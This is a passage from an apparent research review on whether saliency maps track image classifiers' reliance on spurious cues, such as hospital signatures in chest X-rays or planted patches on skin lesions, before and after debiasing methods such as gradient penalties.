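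ActDiff's result on the beam task is the strongest evidence against the maps. Its AUROC rose from 0.20 to 0.68, far more than chance variation could explain, while the overlap rose only from 0.13 to 0.15. But the overlap measures whether attribution is inside the boxes, so it can't show whether attribution has moved away from the cue. The beam's direction changes the appearance of the lungs, shoulders and torso. Attribution could move from the abdomen to a healthy part of the lung without entering a box. Averaged over many images, the ActDiff maps did appear to move towards the lungs, so the overlap score may have missed a real change.

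### A hospital's signature fills the picture

The circle would isolate the cue only if the middle of an X-ray did not reveal the hospital. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to name the source of 400,000 X-rays from four collections, including the two that Viviano and colleagues used. Their best network got these scores (F1, which combines precision and the share of cases found):

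| What the network saw | Average F1 score |
|---|---|
| Lung area, with the top corners covered | 99.3% |
| Heart and lung tissue only | 99.0% |
| Thin outlines of the organs | 88.6% |

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also reports near-perfect recognition of an X-ray's source, and suggests that scanners, image processing and text markers may explain it.

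This doesn't prove that a network trained to find disease uses the signature. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025), a simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray network's internal activations about equally well whether sex had predicted disease in the network's training data (AUROC 0.92) or not (0.91). Yet the network trained on the correlated data was much less accurate for the worst-affected group. Even so, when a signature is present in the heart and lungs, a network that has stopped using the shoulder can still use information about which hospital an X-ray came from.

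ActDiff's maps on the hospital task may therefore have been correct. The networks may have stopped relying on the border, as the maps indicated, but still identified the hospital from the middle of the image, which would explain why the AUROC hardly rose. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be in a specific part of the image. Shuffling the border also keeps its pixel values, so a hospital with darker borders would still be recognisable.

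ActDiff's penalty is based on an intervention, because it measures how much shuffling the border changes the activations. Training that reduces this change should make the border darker on the map, and the overlap did rise from 0.59 to 0.77. The association in the data can't explain the rise, since it was the same for the ordinary networks. Measuring how much shuffling changes the final output of all six kinds of network would have shown whether their maps reflected how much they relied on the border.

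Right for the Right Reasons, which discourages attribution to part of an image, is unsuitable for a cue with no location. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) use it only for artifacts with a clear position, such as a timestamp. For an artificial increase in the brightness of X-rays, they instead look for a direction in the network's activations that represents the artifact, and try to stop the network from using that direction.

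### Crosses and a box

Viviano and colleagues also tested a cue that had a specific location. They trained a network to classify artificial pictures by whether they contained one cross or two. In the training pictures, a small box was in the bottom left corner when there was one cross and in the bottom right when there were two. In the test pictures, the positions were reversed.

The ordinary networks learned the box's position and got an AUROC of 0. The other training methods reduced this problem, although GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons trained unstably and never reached the best performance. Across all the networks in this experiment, higher overlap with the crosses was correlated with higher AUROC. The X-ray networks did not show this correlation, which fits the idea that the spread of the cue was part of the difficulty with X-rays.

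Networks trained with masking generalised well, but their average map did not move away from the box as the other methods' maps did. Shuffling had broken up the box in every training picture, so these networks had never seen it whole and could not learn what its position meant. The map's emphasis on the box therefore seems to be a false alarm caused by novelty or visual prominence, as with the hospital tag on hand X-rays. The same effect might explain why masked training made the shoulders brighter on the chest X-ray maps while the AUROC rose.

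### When the penalty acts on the map

GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons penalise gradients, and the maps in this study also show gradients. A darker border on their maps therefore doesn't prove that the network relies less on the border.

For example, change the two-feature model A so that its output is

0.6s + 0.4(3c² − 2c³)

Its gradient with respect to the cue is 2.4c(1 − c), which is zero at both c = 0 and c = 1. If the cue takes only these values in the training data, a gradient penalty on the cue is zero, and so is the cue's value on every gradient map. But changing the cue from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.4, as in the original model.

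Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, address this problem by penalising the largest gradient within a range of changes to the irrelevant features. In the example, that maximum is 0.6, at c = ½. The output can't change by more than the maximum gradient times the size of the change to the features, so a small maximum limits the network's reliance on them over that range. Finding the maximum exactly is impractical for large networks, so they estimate it by sampling or searching, or calculate an upper bound on it.

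On digit images with a planted cue, accuracy for the worst-affected group was 22% with ordinary training, 85% with Right for the Right Reasons and 95% with the calculated limit. These accuracies are again indirect evidence of reliance. Ghitu and colleagues also intervened on a set of ordinary photographs, perturbing the relevant and irrelevant areas and comparing the effects. Their score for relative sensitivity to the relevant area was 48 with ordinary training, 52 with Right for the Right Reasons and 69 with the search method.

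Penalising an explanation can also make it worse at detecting the problem that remains. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) used explanations to reduce racial bias in hate-speech classifiers, then tested whether explanations could still identify biased predictions. Occlusion mostly could, but attention-based explanations became much less useful, particularly when the debiasing had also used attention.

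### Before and after the correction

Several recent studies correct a network and compare its explanations, but few also measure reliance by intervention. In *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise smiles in photographs where smiling was correlated with wearing a necktie. They then applied several correction methods, using more photographs with the same correlation. The methods that made error rates more similar for people with and without neckties also tended to move attribution away from the necktie area.

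But they compared different people and did not edit neckties into or out of the pictures. One of the corrections only changes the cut-off for deciding that someone is smiling. This can make the error rates more similar without altering the network, so the maps correctly stayed the same. The gap in error rates therefore doesn't measure reliance.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, came closer to measuring reliance directly. They edited the weights of trained networks using pairs of pictures with and without a cue. In a test on small photographs, they added a pattern associated with one class. The original network was 5.6 percentage points more accurate on pictures of that class when the pattern was present. An edit based on 20 cleaned pictures reduced the difference to 0.1 points. In an example with a different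 planted cue, the edited network's attribution map highlighted the animal again. A few such maps aren't enough to show how closely attribution followed the fall in reliance.

The corrected network needs to be tested because a correction can fail. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes removing 40 of the 512 neurons in a late layer of a skin-cancer classifier because they responded to irrelevant features such as rulers, plasters and red skin. Adding a red tint to pictures still lowered accuracy on harmless lesions by more than 20%, so maps that still highlighted red skin would have been right about this network.

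Hesse and colleagues did both parts of the comparison in their experiment with coloured patches on skin lesions. On benign lesions with a patch, as in the training data, the patch received 40% of the attribution in the ordinary network, 8% in the network with one penalty and 7% in the network with two. These maps alone show almost no difference between the two corrected networks, but a patch on a malignant lesion misled the network with one penalty much more often than the network with two.
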